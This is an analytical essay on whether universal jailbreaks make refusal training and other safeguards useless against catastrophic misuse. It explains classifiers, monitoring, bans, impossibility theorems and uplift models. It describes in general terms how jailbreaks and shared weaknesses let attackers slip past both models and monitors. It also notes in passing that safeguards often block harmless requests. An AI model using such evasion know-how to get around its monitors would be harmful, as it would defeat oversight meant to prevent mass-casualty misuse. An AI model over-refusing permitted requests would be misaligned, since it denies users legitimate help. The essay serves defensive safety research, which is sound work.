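# Does universal jailbreakability make refusal training irrelevant to catastrophic risk?

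## The claim and the terms needed to test it

Large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, learn a lot of chemistry, biology and programming from their training text. Some of that knowledge could help a person build a weapon or attack a computer network. Developers therefore use refusal training, which teaches a model to decline certain requests, and add other protections. All these measures against misuse are called safeguards. A jailbreak is any technique that gets a model to give help its safeguards should have blocked. The gravest concern is catastrophic misuse. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) gives tens of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage as examples of harm on that scale.

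Developers rely more on safeguards as models improve. In *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025) expected that safeguards "might soon become load bearing for safe deployment", because OpenAI and Anthropic had both warned that their models were nearing capability thresholds, the levels of dangerous ability at which a developer has said it will require stronger protections.

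Yet expert testers keep breaking the safeguards. The *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025 by the UK government's AI Security Institute, records a universal jailbreak for every system the institute had tested. A universal jailbreak is roughly a single reusable method that works on most harmful requests in a domain. In its June 2026 *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, Anthropic thought it likely that someone would eventually find universal jailbreaks, though no tester had yet found one for its new model, Claude Fable 5, which it had released despite this risk.

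One possible conclusion is that refusals do nothing against catastrophic misuse, and that a model is safe only if it lacks the dangerous capability. Whether this follows depends on what the safeguards do and what a universal jailbreak defeats.

### How refusal training works

A model acquires most of its knowledge in pre-training, when it learns to predict the next piece of text across a large collection of documents. Refusal training comes later, in post-training. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) describes the usual procedure. The developer collects harmful requests with harmless replies, and adds ordinary requests with helpful answers because a model that refused everything would be useless. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate the harmless replies. In preference training, each example pairs a harmless reply with a harmful reply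 to the same request and labels the harmless one as better. This training makes the model more likely to give the preferred kind of reply. A developer can also put an instruction to refuse in the system prompt, the text a model receives before a conversation, but fine-tuning gives better results.

All of this changes how the model tends to answer but leaves most of what it knows in place. The Google DeepMind document cites one group of researchers who argued that fine-tuning puts only a thin "wrapper" around capabilities the model already has, and another who found that most of the effect of current methods comes from changes to the first few words or word fragments of a reply. A refusal that depends so much on how the reply begins is easy to bypass.

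Better training may help, though the evidence so far is discouraging. Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026), in *Beyond Shallow Alignment*, trained three models of eight to nine billion parameters to refuse, using supervised fine-tuning, fine-tuning on written reasoning that justifies each safety decision, and a form of preference training. The method affected how the models computed a refusal internally, but none achieved all three of the researchers' goals: refusal that does not depend on a few fragile components, no loss of general ability, and behaviour that small, targeted edits can correct. These models are small, so the result may not carry over to the largest ones.

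The standard response to jailbreaks is adversarial training, in which developers repeatedly search for inputs that break the model and train it to behave correctly on them. In image recognition, researchers have written more than 9,000 papers on the same problem over a decade, yet anyone with full access to an image classifier can still fool it easily. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* accepts that total robustness to jailbreaks may be unachievable and recommends adding other layers of defense.

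### What the other safeguards add

Safety classifiers are separate AI systems, usually smaller than the model they guard, that check requests or replies and block harmful ones. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, explain how Anthropic builds them. Anthropic writes a list of permitted and restricted categories of content, and a model without refusal training generates example requests and replies for each category. Anthropic then varies these examples through translation, paraphrase and known jailbreaking techniques, and trains the classifiers on them. One classifier reads the request. Another reads the reply as the model produces it, estimates after every fragment how likely the complete reply is to be harmful, and cuts the reply off once the estimate passes a set level. A jailbreak that works on the model must therefore also get past both classifiers. The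 request classifier also blocks attempts to agree on a code that would disguise a harmful reply, which the reply classifier might miss.

Besides the current exchange, monitoring can draw on earlier conversations with the same user, other users' conversations and background information about the user, so it can detect a project that someone has spread over many innocuous-looking requests. To keep costs down, a small model can screen everything and pass uncertain cases to a larger one. Human reviewers are much slower but may be harder to trick. When monitoring flags someone, the developer can end the conversation or switch the user to a weaker model.

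Account bans penalize failed jailbreak attempts. In the safety case by Clymer and colleagues, a hypothetical developer suspends an account after repeated suspicious requests, then warns the user, then bans the account, and reports the worst cases to the police after human review. Bans matter because finding a jailbreak normally takes many failed attempts, which *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) says are probably easier to spot than successful ones. Identity checks make it harder to evade a ban by opening a new account. Developers can also use them to give vetted researchers the full model and everyone else a version without the dangerous capability.

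Patching limits how long a jailbreak stays useful. The same hypothetical developer pays a bounty for reported jailbreaks, and buys them on black markets if the price falls to what a novice might pay. It adds each one to the training data for the model and its classifiers, and updates both every 24 hours, though real developers may be slower.

Of these safeguards, only refusal training is built into the model. The others run on servers that the developer or a partner controls, so they can protect a closed model, which users reach only through those servers. Anyone can download an open-weight model and alter it. The UK AI Security Institute points out that basic techniques can cheaply remove the trained refusals, that the user can disable any extra monitoring, and that the developer cannot patch downloaded copies.

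### Three definitions of a universal jailbreak

Sharma and colleagues define a universal jailbreak as a way of prompting that reliably gets past safeguards on the vast majority of queries in a specific domain and draws out highly detailed, specific harmful information. They had in mind a non-expert who wants a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. This attacker cannot check scientific claims, so the answers must be reliably correct. The work has many steps, so help with a few is not enough, and the technical procedures require more than general knowledge.

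In their 2025 safety case, Clymer and colleagues define a universal jailbreak more strictly. It is a procedure, either automatic or trivial for a person to carry out, that turns any question into an input that the model answers just as the unrestricted model would answer the original question. The unrestricted model is the same model with no safeguards.

*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), from the Berkeley research nonprofit FAR.AI, instead calls an attack universal if it succeeds on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a domain. FAR.AI wanted to compare what it costs to break different developers' models, and this threshold suits that purpose because a machine can check it across several hundred thousand prompts.

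The same attack can meet one of these definitions and fail another. Suppose a project needs answers to ten separate questions, and a jailbreak has a 75% chance of working on each, independently of the others. The attacker will get all ten answers about 6% of the time. With a 95% chance per question, that rises to about 60%, and with unrestricted access the safeguards would block nothing. This calculation is crude, since an attacker can retry or fill the gaps from a textbook. Still, an attack just above FAR.AI's bar could leave a non-expert stuck where an unrestricted model would not.

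Success rates also do not measure the quality of the answers. The UK AI Security Institute's jailbreaks come close to meeting the strict definition on this point, because they extract forbidden information with accuracy near that of a similarly capable model with no safeguards. However, its measurements of attack effort count how often a model complies, and the institute cautions that compliance may not indicate risk because it does not show whether the information is correct or whether a novice could use it.

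A jailbreak's breadth also differs from its danger. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) separates universal jailbreaks from narrow ones, which unlock some specific harmful behaviour, and from minor ones, which unlock only requests that were probably benign. In a draft severity scale for cybersecurity jailbreaks, Anthropic scores breadth separately from capability gain, which is how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond the tools already available. A jailbreak with no capability gain gets the lowest rating however broad it is. Anthropic's example is Log4Shell, a serious software vulnerability that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that led a model to the flaw at that time would have been severe, assuming no other tool could find it, but the same jailbreak would score zero today because every scanner detects the flaw.

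Clymer and colleagues concede that their kind of safety case is difficult to make where a small number of requests can cause significant harm. In those cases a narrow jailbreak may be all an attacker needs, so proof that a model has no universal jailbreak would provide little assurance of safety.

### The argument and its two readings

The case against refusals runs as follows.

1. Every safeguarded model has a universal jailbreak.
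2. People who seek to cause mass harm will obtain it.
3. The jailbroken model helps them as much as an unrestricted one would.
4. So refusals remove no risk.
5. So the case that a model is safe must rest on its limited capability.

The argument must use the same definition of a universal jailbreak throughout. On the strict definition, a jailbroken model gives the same answers as an unrestricted one by definition, but it is hard to show that every model has such a jailbreak. On FAR.AI's definition, it is much easier to show that jailbreaks exist, but experiments are needed to establish whether a jailbroken model helps as much as an unrestricted one. An argument that uses FAR.AI's definition in premise 1 and the strict one in premise 3 does not support its conclusion.

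The argument also depends more than it seems to on the premise that attackers will obtain the jailbreak. A jailbreak that government experts have found and reported in confidence doesn't help a terrorist. The attacker has to find or buy one, keep an account open long enough to use it, and finish before the developer patches it. If that takes months or rare skill, refusals stop some of the people who would otherwise have tried, and so remove some risk.

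Refusals might still remove too little risk. Buhl and colleagues describe a safety case as a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough in a given context of use. Companies in nuclear power and aviation already write them. Their sketch of a safety case for AI sets a limit on the chance that a system causes an event with at least 1,000 deaths, and a chance of one in ten million per year or more is unacceptable. Under a limit like that, a developer could be unable to justify a release even if refusals halved the risk. The conclusion about capability could therefore be right even if the claim that refusals remove no risk is wrong.

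"Refusals" can mean either refusal training or every safeguard. If it means refusal training, the argument is that this training fails on its own. Few developers would object, and the conclusion about capability does not follow, because classifiers, monitoring and bans might still prevent misuse. If it means every safeguard, the conclusion seriously challenges how companies release their most capable models.

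The UK institute's finding supports more than the narrow reading, since some of the systems it broke had real-time monitoring as well as refusal training. It does not establish the broad reading, because a test of whether experts can extract answers may not test whether an attacker could keep an account. Clymer and colleagues recommend measuring bans in a separate exercise, because testers who keep losing their accounts spend less time looking for jailbreaks. For an open-weight model, the two readings are nearly the same, since a user who runs a private copy can remove every safeguard except those trained into the model.

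### Inability arguments and safeguards arguments

Clymer and colleagues (2024) sort arguments for the safety of an AI system into four categories, which they illustrate with a robber who might steal a diamond. In an inability argument, the robber is an infant who cannot walk, so the diamond is safe even without a guard. In a control argument, the robber could steal it but is in jail. In a trustworthiness argument, the robber is free and able to steal it but is firmly committed to obeying the law. In a deference argument, the owner hires a security service and takes the manager's word that the diamond is safe. The AI counterpart of that manager is a credible AI adviser. They intend deference arguments for much more powerful systems, and these arguments have little bearing on jailbreaks.

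In this scheme, robustness to jailbreaks is a form of trustworthiness, while filters on inputs and outputs are control measures. On the narrow reading of the claim, a developer can't trust the model's own behaviour, and on the broad reading the developer can't contain the model either. In practice developers combine the two in a safeguards argument, in which they accept that the model is dangerous but argue that the measures around it make it safe enough. Both parts depend on nobody having stolen or published the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained system. An inability argument has to hold even if anyone can download the model and remove every restriction.

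That makes an inability argument attractive, and Buhl and colleagues observe that it is the one implicit in companies' existing safety frameworks. But the argument will fail once models become capable enough. Clymer and colleagues rate tests for dangerous capabilities as strong evidence that developers can gather now, but rate their scalability as weak, because a system able to automate half of all cognitive work would probably have some of those capabilities. The 2025 safety case begins after a developer has found in its own tests that the unrestricted model gives meaningful uplift, an increase in an attacker's chance of success or in the expected harm. The developer can then no longer make an inability argument. If safeguards arguments fail too, it must either remove the capability or keep the model from the public.

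Each step needs different evidence. Red-team tests, in which hired or volunteer experts attack a system, show whether universal jailbreaks exist and how hard they are to find. Theoretical work can help answer whether a developer could ever eliminate them. It is harder to test whether people who want to cause mass harm would obtain one, and the most direct evidence is the record of what real attackers have tried and how far they got. Researchers can compare answers from jailbroken and unrestricted models to learn whether the jailbroken model helps as much. Experiments in removing capabilities from models show whether a developer who gave up on safeguards would have an alternative.

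Trials that measure the uplift from an unrestricted model matter to the whole argument, because no jailbreak can provide more uplift than the unrestricted model does. If that uplift is small, there is little risk for refusals to remove, and a universal jailbreak makes almost no difference.

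## What theory says about safeguards that can be broken

The argument against refusals starts from the premise that every safeguarded model has a universal jailbreak. This premise has some mathematical support, since researchers have proved that several kinds of safeguard can never be complete. But these proofs show only that a way past the safeguard exists, and an attacker still has to find it. Simple models of the attacker's time and risk of getting caught show how much difference the need to search can make.

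### What the impossibility theorems prove

*Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models* (Wolf, Avnery and colleagues, 2023) treats a model trained to avoid some behaviour as a mixture of a well-behaved and a badly behaved source of text. It assumes that the bad source keeps some weight, however small, and that its text differs measurably from the good source's. Under these assumptions, some prompt will always make the whole model behave almost as badly as the bad source alone. Training that makes a behaviour rare without removing it therefore cannot protect against every prompt.

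The theorem also sets an upper limit on the length of the shortest working prompt, and this limit grows only with the logarithm of the bad source's rarity. Making the bad source a thousand times rarer adds a fixed number of sentences to the limit, and making it a million times rarer adds only twice that number. Wolf and colleagues still see a "silver lining", because capping prompt length could in theory protect a well-trained model. But they also found hints that the usual preference training makes the two sources easier to tell apart, which shortens the prompt needed. In their experiment, about three sentences were enough to draw disagreeable replies from the chat version of Llama 2 13B, a small open-weight model from Meta.

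The theorem guarantees bad behaviour but not technical skill. A model can be disagreeable without any such skill, and a model willing to help with a weapon can still give wrong instructions. The theorem also covers only the model itself, so it doesn't apply to safety classifiers or account bans.

*On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) studies filters that check prompts or replies from outside the model, as safety classifiers do. It proves that for some language models, no prompt filter that runs much faster than the model can tell harmful prompts from innocent ones. The speed condition is realistic, since a filter as large as the model would be expensive and would itself need to be made safe. The proof also assumes that time-lock puzzles exist, which anyone can set quickly but nobody can solve without a known amount of computation.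 A related theorem covers filters on replies, and holds even if the filter has more computing power than the model. It applies only where harm is hard to judge from the reply, because a filter is easy to build where harm is easy to recognise.

The theorem by Ball and colleagues shows that some models have this property, not that all do. They constructed a model for the proof and concede that it may behave in a contrived way, and the theorem does not show that any commercial model is like it. They answer that weaknesses in cryptography have often looked artificial until someone exploited them, and cite a 2016 attack on Ethereum smart contracts that took more than $60 million through a flaw once thought to be a theoretical edge case. This is a good reason not to rely on filters alone, but it doesn't indicate how long a particular filter will keep working.

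Bhatt, Munshi and colleagues (2026), in *The Defense Trilemma*, proved that a filter that rewrites prompts before the model sees them cannot do three things at once: rewrite similar prompts in similar ways, leave safe prompts unchanged, and make every reply safe. They checked the proof with Lean, a program that verifies mathematics. Prompts shade gradually from safe to unsafe, so a filter that meets the first two conditions must also leave unchanged some prompts exactly on the border. Under further conditions, some clearly unsafe prompts get through as well. But the theorem does not cover most of the safeguards developers use. Bhatt and colleagues list refusal training, filters on replies, human review and classifiers that reject prompts outright among the exclusions.

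None of these theorems shows how much effort it takes to find a jailbreak. Every password-protected account has a string of characters that opens it, but passwords are still useful because the string can take many guesses to find and a site can lock the account after five of them. Wolf and colleagues' theorem does bound the length of the prompt, but a short prompt can be hard to find, just as a short password can be hard to guess. The same theorem applies to a model that an amateur can jailbreak in ten minutes and to one that takes a team of experts a year.

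Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* therefore aims to make improper access to dangerous capabilities "difficult or unappealing". The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2026), a think tank, considers all models fundamentally vulnerable, because a model learns the boundary between acceptable and unacceptable requests from examples and never learns it perfectly. But it finds that developers can harden their defences enough to keep attacks to a minimum, though they often block harmless requests in the process.

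### Whether safety belongs to the model at all

Some objections to refusals don't depend on jailbreaks. Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI safety is not a model property*, argue that whether a request is harmful often depends on information the model doesn't have. Their main example is a phishing email, which may tell someone about an urgent deadline and ask them to open a link. The only malicious content is on the linked page, which the attacker never gives the model. To refuse to write phishing emails, a model would have to refuse to write any emails. Similarly, a propagandist can ask for accurate summaries of real news and add the misleading context afterwards.

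Narayanan and Kapoor apply the same reasoning to biological weapons. Much of the information is already on the internet, they argue, and the hard parts are getting materials, growing cells without killing them or infecting oneself, and spreading the result. Most questions that come up in this work are about biology in general, so a model would have to refuse to assist with any bioengineering to be sure of giving no help. They conclude that the main defences against misuse must be outside the model, at the points where attackers use what it produces. Against phishing, that means email scanners and lists of blocked web addresses. They also recommend judging each release by its marginal risk, the risk it adds to what attackers can already do with other tools.

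Narayanan and Kapoor's argument against treating safety as a property of the model counts against refusals and equally against the idea that a model is safe only if it lacks the dangerous capability. A model unable to help with any step of a biological attack would have to lack most bioengineering knowledge. Anyone who fully accepts their argument should expect capability removal to disappoint for the same reason as refusals.

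The best reply is that the model is one of several places to intervene, and that the value of intervening there varies from case to case. O'Keefe (2024) takes this position in *AI safety is sometimes a model property*, arguing that blanket statements excluding either the model or its surroundings do not help. Narayanan and Kapoor's own exceptions support this view. They agree that a model should refuse to produce child sexual abuse material, which is harmful however it is used. They also think refusing to generate any nude images is a worthwhile trade-off for many developers, even though a model cannot tell whether the person shown has consented. Refusing to write any emails would be hard to justify because so many people need them.

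The value of a refusal depends on how many legitimate users it turns away and how much it slows an attacker down. Phishing is close to the worst case on both counts. A weapons project is more mixed, because most of its questions may be ordinary biology, but some are probably questions that few legitimate users ask, and a developer can block those without turning many people away. If the attacker has no other way past the steps those questions cover, the refusals matter even though the model answers everything else.

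Narayanan and Kapoor also concede that closed models have a notable advantage, because their developers can review past user requests. They consider this far easier than building safety into the model, partly because a real attack can later serve as evidence of the user's intent. The threat of suspension or prosecution may also deter people. In 2024 they saw no reliable evidence of how well this worked, because developers published so little. Their case is strong against relying on refusal training alone but much weaker against safeguards as a whole.

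### Adding up the attacker's time

In their 2025 safety case, Clymer and colleagues convert the effort of getting past safeguards into an estimate of harm. Their attacker is a novice with less than $30,000 and little or no relevant experience. An attempt is a project on which such a person spends more than two weeks. The calculation uses four quantities:

- *a*, the expected number of attempts in a year
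- *D*, the expected damage from one successful attempt
- *f(t)*, the distribution of the time *t* that attackers put in before they stop
- *p(t)*, the chance that an attacker who puts in time *t* succeeds

For each length of time, the model multiplies the chance of success by how common that degree of persistence is. Adding up the results gives the chance that an average attempt succeeds. Multiplying this by the number of attempts and the damage per success gives the expected harm in a year:

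R = aD ∫ p(t) f(t) dt

The developer calculates this for three situations, each with its own success curve *p(t)*: no AI model, an unrestricted model, and a model with safeguards. The uplift of the released model is the risk with safeguards minus the risk with no model. (The paper prints the unrestricted model's curve in its formula for the case with no model. This must be a slip, because the uplift of an unrestricted model would then be zero.)

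Safeguards enter the calculation as lost time. Suppose an attacker makes *Q* useful requests a day. With an unrestricted model, *r* requests take r/Q days. With safeguards, the attacker also spends a total of E(r) days getting around them, so the same progress takes r/Q + E(r) days:

p_safeguarded(r/Q + E(r)) = p_unrestricted(r/Q)

Attackers can still reach the same chance of success, but they reach it later, and some of them will have given up by then.

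To estimate E(r), the developer hires testers to attack the safeguards and records how many harmful requests each tester gets answered and how many hours they spend. A grader scores each reply from 0 (no help) to 1 (as helpful as the unrestricted model's reply). The developer then adds the time testers would have lost to account bans. No comparable test exists for the number of attempts, the damage or the persistence of attackers, so the developer has to ask experts.

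A universal jailbreak changes the shape of E(r). Evasion time keeps growing over the project if every request needs a new trick, but an attacker with one method that works on everything spends very little time on evasion after finding or buying it.

An invented example with round numbers shows how much this matters. Suppose there are 50 attempts a year, and the time attackers persist follows an exponential distribution with a mean of 30 days, so many give up early and a few continue for months. The example ignores the two-week minimum. Attackers who persist long enough to complete the project have a 10% chance of success, and nobody succeeds sooner. The project takes 240 days without AI and 60 days with an unrestricted model. Safeguards that attackers must get around repeatedly add 60 days to the time with an unrestricted model. A universal jailbreak replaces those added days with a one-time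 delay of 5 days.

| Situation | Days needed | Attackers who last that long | Expected successes a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 240 | 0.03% | 0.002 |
| Unrestricted model | 60 | 13.5% | 0.68 |
| Safeguards with a recurring cost | 120 | 1.8% | 0.09 |
| Safeguards with a universal jailbreak | 65 | 11.5% | 0.57 |

With the unrestricted model, about seven of the 50 attackers last the necessary 60 days and a tenth of those succeed, which gives 0.68 successes a year. Safeguards cut this by 86% as long as attackers have to keep working to evade them, but by only 15% once the five-day universal jailbreak is available.

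How much risk safeguards remove depends on how long a jailbreak takes to obtain. In the example, they remove a share of 1 − e^(−E/30), where E is the total number of days spent on evasion. If a universal jailbreak takes six hours to obtain, safeguards remove less than 1% of the risk. If it takes 30 days, they remove 63%, and if it takes 90 days, 95%. The argument against refusals leads to the same conclusion in all three cases because each jailbreak is universal.

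Attackers' persistence matters nearly as much. If they persist for an average of 90 days instead of 30, the recurring safeguards remove only 49% of the risk, and safeguards that take five days to jailbreak remove about 5%. Delay reduces risk most when attackers give up easily, and those attackers may not be the ones governments worry about most.

Even safeguards that work may leave more risk than a developer can accept. In the example, the expected rate with safeguards is about one success every 11 years, compared with about one every 600 years without AI.

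FAR.AI found in its *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) that the strength of safeguards varies greatly between companies and between kinds of risk, and warned that attackers stopped by one model could switch to another. Suppose a second developer in the example offers an equally capable model with a five-day universal jailbreak. Expected successes would then stay at about 0.57 a year however much the first developer improved its safeguards, but would rise to 0.68 if it removed them.

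Clymer and colleagues list six assumptions behind their model and admit that some are false, though a developer can choose numbers that err on the side of caution. One assumption is that the AI affects risk only by saving time. The model therefore doesn't cover advice that would make a weapon deadlier, or give a novice a chance of success that no amount of time would otherwise bring. The model also assumes that attackers make the same requests in the same order as they would with an unrestricted model. Real attackers can skip a blocked question and look for the answer in a textbook, in which case the model overstates what the safeguards achieve. In the example, an attacker would never have reason to spend more than 180 days on evasion, because by then they could have finished without AI.

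Defences outside the model fit into the same formula. Clymer and colleagues point out that measures to make society more resilient reduce the damage from a successful attack or the chance that an attack succeeds, rather than making safeguards harder to evade. These defences still work after a jailbreak, and Narayanan and Kapoor want to prioritise them.

### When a universal jailbreak appears after release

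Safeguards may hold when a developer releases a model and fail later. Clymer and colleagues simulated a worst case in which attackers start their projects at random times and, on a chosen date, a universal jailbreak appears that makes the safeguards useless. Risk then climbs quickly and levels off at a higher rate. With their example numbers, the risk passed the developer's threshold three months after the jailbreak appeared.

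The delay exists because a jailbreak gives attackers a better assistant, but they still have to grow the cells and buy the equipment. The hypothetical developer has promised to correct a dangerous deployment within one month of a warning, either by repairing the safeguards or, in an extreme case, by restricting access to the model. Since it has three months available and needs one to respond, it has about two months to discover the jailbreak, so it keeps paying testers to look for jailbreaks after release.

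The first of the simulation's three assumptions is that a model whose safeguards have failed behaves exactly like the unrestricted model. This is close to realistic for the most capable models, though it once looked pessimistic because earlier research had found that complicated jailbreaks make a model's answers worse. In *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested 28 jailbreaks on Anthropic's Claude models with five benchmarks. The small Haiku 4.5 lost an average of 33.1% of its performance when jailbroken, while the much more capable Opus 4.6, at its highest reasoning setting, lost only 7.7%. Performance fell more on tasks that needed a lot of reasoning than on tasks that needed recall. Zhu and colleagues, who work at Anthropic, recommend that safety cases for the most capable models should not count on jailbreaks to degrade the answers.

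The simulation also assumes that an attacker who is partway through a project when the jailbreak appears continues from that point at the faster pace. This seems reasonable, although some attackers might have to redo work they got wrong before they had help.

The assumption most likely to fail is that the jailbreak doesn't change how many people try, or when. News of a working jailbreak could attract people who would not otherwise have tried. If attempts in the invented example doubled to 100 a year, expected successes with the jailbreak would rise from 0.57 to 1.15.

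Clymer and colleagues call their uplift model a toy model with highly uncertain parameters, and the one-month deadline is arbitrary, so the three months are not a forecast for any real system. The simulation does show that a developer can have enough time to act between a universal jailbreak and a catastrophe, but only when the harmful project is slow. If a jailbreak let someone cause large-scale harm within a few days, a one-month response would come too late. Clymer and colleagues leave that case as an open problem.

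### Catching an attacker over many requests

In the uplift model, a ban only delays the user, but a developer that knows who its users are can also end an attempt. This possibility is central to a debate about how much developers need to improve the AI models themselves.

Redwood Research's *Managing catastrophic misuse without robust AI* began as a reply to Aidan O'Gara, who had argued for research on adversarial robustness, a model's ability to withstand inputs designed to break it. He argued that progress had been slow over the previous decade, and that misuse becomes a serious danger if future models can help build weapons and anyone can jailbreak them. Monitoring doesn't easily solve this, because the monitors are AI models too and attackers can try to fool them. People could read every request instead, but this is expensive. At 15 seconds per request, reviewing a subscriber's 300 monthly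 requests would take 75 minutes. At $15 an hour, that costs $18.75, nearly all of a $20 subscription.

Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit, agreed that better robustness would help but doubted that it was necessary. It argued in a post that models no more robust than GPT-4 or Claude 2, both from 2023, could be enough if the developer takes advantage of the fact that an attacker needs many requests. Redwood assumed that a biological attack would take hundreds or perhaps thousands of requests, because a novice would need the equivalent of many hours of expert advice.

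In their plan, the main model has had no training on biology. Customers who need biology use a separate service, where they must prove their identity, for instance with a passport, and might pay five times the normal price. Several monitoring models check the requests and answers. They differ in their training and in how much of the conversation they see, so a trick that gets past one may not get past the others. Human experts read the most suspicious exchanges. If they find evidence of a planned attack, the developer bans the user for life and informs the FBI. The developer also permanently bans anyone who tries to jailbreak the model.

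The monitors can then miss most harmful requests and still catch most attackers. Suppose human reviewers can read one exchange in a thousand, and that when the monitors flag only that many, they catch a given harmful request from a skilled attacker 5% of the time. If each request carries an independent risk of being caught, the chance of getting 100 requests through is 0.95^100, or about 0.6%. The developer would catch the other 99.4% of such attackers before they finish.

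That is impressive against one attacker but much less so against many. With 200 attackers, the developer should expect about one to escape, and the chance that at least one does is about 70%. Redwood Research anticipated this objection and suggests that the developer shut the service down, or make the monitoring much more reliable, once more than three FBI investigations are open. If all 200 attackers started at the same time, the monitors would catch about ten of them on their first request, so the developer would soon know something was wrong. The rule then works if the human reviewers are quick. Better monitors would also help a great deal, since raising the chance of detection per request from 5% to 10% cuts the chance that any of the 200 escapes from 70% to about 0.5%.

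All of this assumes that each request carries a separate risk of being caught. The *Second Key Update* to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) makes a similar point about safeguards in general, that all current techniques are flawed but layers of them can offer much stronger protection, because when one fails another may still succeed. A jailbreak that defeats the model and the monitors together removes this advantage. An attacker who has one faces no risk on any request, so the developer's chance of catching that attacker over a hundred requests falls from 99.4% to zero.

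Even a few such attackers make a large difference. Suppose one attacker in ten has a jailbreak that always fools the monitors, while the other nine have the usual 5% chance of being caught on each request. The monitors would still catch 4.5% of first requests, so a simple test would show almost no change. If every request had an independent 4.5% chance of being caught, the developer would catch 99% of attackers over 100 requests. Instead, it would catch only about 89%, and with 200 attackers it would almost certainly miss several. The developer cannot detect this weakness from the average detection rate per request, which is the easiest number to measure.

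Redwood Research acknowledges that its plan would fail against a user who could consistently get past the monitors. It hopes that such a jailbreak would be very hard to develop when every failed attempt may lead to a ban. To test this, it proposes having a team of biologists and jailbreaking experts try to complete about 50 varied requests. The plan passes only if the team would very probably get caught. If each request carried an independent 5% chance of detection, the chance of catching the team at least once would be about 92%. The exercise tests directly for the shared weakness, because the team would be looking for it.

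There is now more reason to worry about this than when Redwood Research wrote. According to Zhu and colleagues, the strongest known jailbreak against deployed classifiers evades them almost perfectly and leaves the model's abilities nearly intact. Classifiers are only part of the plan, and anyone who needed many failed attempts to develop a jailbreak would have risked a ban. But someone who bought or copied the finished method would not need those attempts.

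The developer is also less likely to catch an attacker who needs only a little help. If each request has a 5% chance of being caught, the developer catches 79% of attackers who need 30 requests, 40% of those who need ten, and 5% of those who need one. Redwood Research notes that between one and 30 requests might be dangerous, for example if a model had unusually good ideas or pointed the user to exactly the right source. Redwood doubts that so few requests would help much with a biological attack but thinks the whole disagreement might depend on whether they would.

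### Biology and cybercrime

Biological attacks and cybercrime, the two kinds of misuse that worry developers most, put different demands on safeguards. In Redwood Research's account, the danger in biology comes from a small number of people for whom a few hundred requests could be enough, and failing to stop even one of them could be catastrophic. Cybercrime is already an industry with thousands or tens of thousands of paid hackers. A model that is not vastly better than they are does harm mainly by making their work cheaper, and that harm builds up over many attacks. Redwood suggests that letting through no more than 100,000 criminal requests might be enough to keep the added damage below $100 million.

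A developer can therefore accept less reliable detection in cybercrime, because each missed request does little damage. If each request had a 5% chance of being detected, an account would last about 20 requests on average before being banned, and 100,000 requests would use up about 5,000 accounts. But the rest of the plan is harder to carry out. Bans are easy to evade without passport checks, and the developer can't move programming to a separate service that requires them, because it is among the main things customers pay for. The monitoring must also be cheap enough to run on all traffic. Redwood Research suggests that the developer should estimate the total number of criminal requests and the likely damage, and introduce identity checks if the damage reaches a set level.

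An extra $100 million in cybercrime damage would be hard to see from outside, so the developer would have to rely on its own records of what users had asked. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) starts from an estimate that cybercrime costs the world about $500 billion a year, with a plausible range from $100 billion to $1 trillion. The extra $100 million is 0.02% of the central figure.

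Attackers in cybersecurity and biology also gain from AI in different ways. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) measures uplift as the chance that an attack succeeds with AI divided by the chance without it. Criminals who attack for profit waste less on failures when this ratio rises. The best current AI raised the chance of success in all the paper's modelled scenarios except one data breach and one espionage scenario. A small ratio can matter when there are many attacks. If AI raises the success rate from 10% to 12%, the ratio is only 1.2, but 10,000 attacks will produce 200 more successes. In biology, where there may be a few dozen attempts in a year or none, the same ratio would usually make no observable difference.

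The contrast between cybercrime and the biological case depends on Redwood Research's assumption that models are not vastly better than human hackers. OpenAI's highest risk level for cybersecurity, which Anterola and colleagues quote, describes a model that can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems without human help. One successful session with such a model could do enormous damage, so cybercrime would resemble the worst version of the biological case, in which an attacker needs few requests and a ban comes too late.

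Anterola and colleagues have tried to put both fields into a single formula. Expected harm is the number of attempts, multiplied by the chance of success and the harm per success. This resembles the model by Clymer and colleagues, except that AI can increase the number of attempts as well as their chance of success. Anterola and colleagues then multiply the result by a factor that depends on how the developer releases the AI model. The factor is 1 for a closed model available to the public, lower if only approved users have access, and possibly higher than 1 for an open-weight model.

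They could fill in the formula for cybercrime, although the values for attack volumes, success rates and release conditions are their own illustrative judgements. Their evidence was strongest for the total cost of cybercrime and weakest for the effect of release conditions, the part of the formula that would reflect the value of safeguards. They found the evidence on biology too thin to support any figure.

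## Red-team tests of how hard universal jailbreaks are to find

Red-team tests are the most direct way to estimate how long an attacker needs to find a universal jailbreak. Testers found one in ten minutes on one system but found none in more than 1,700 hours on another.

### How testers run and score an attack

A weapons project needs answers to many forbidden questions, so getting a model to answer one proves little. In their January 2025 study of Anthropic's classifiers, Sharma and colleagues therefore gave testers the same ten forbidden questions and asked for a single method that would get all ten answered. The questions concerned chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, but the researchers chose ones whose answers would not be dangerous in themselves.

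To set up the scoring, the unrestricted model answers each question, and a language model turns those answers into a rubric, a checklist of the facts that a useful reply contains. A grading model then counts how many of these facts appear in a tester's reply. If the unrestricted model averages eight points out of twelve, a reply with four points has half the detail, and the researchers paid for replies with that much detail. They also applied a stricter standard, which required about as much detail as the unrestricted model gives.

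Some conditions favoured the testers. Anthropic told them how the defences worked. After a first submission, they learned which answers had passed and could usually try once more. A real attacker without scientific training would not get that feedback. But the top bounty was $15,000, and answers with half the detail were enough to earn it, so testers had little reason to look for a better jailbreak.

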